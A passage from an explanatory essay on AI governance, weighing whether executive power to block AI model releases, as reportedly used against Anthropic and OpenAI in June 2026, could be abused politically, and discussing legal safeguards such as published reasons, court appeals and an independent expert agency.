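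The remaining question is whether the policy could itself concentrate power. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The administration lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. Officials who can block dangerous models may also be able to block a model because its maker has criticised the president.

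Amodei would limit the power to block models to four named risks and add protections against political favouritism, though his essay doesn't specify those protections. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons for blocking a model, and could give companies a quick appeal to a court. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, which would put the power on a firmer legal basis. A president who could dismiss the agency's head at will could still pressure the agency, so the law would also have to say who can remove the head and on what grounds.
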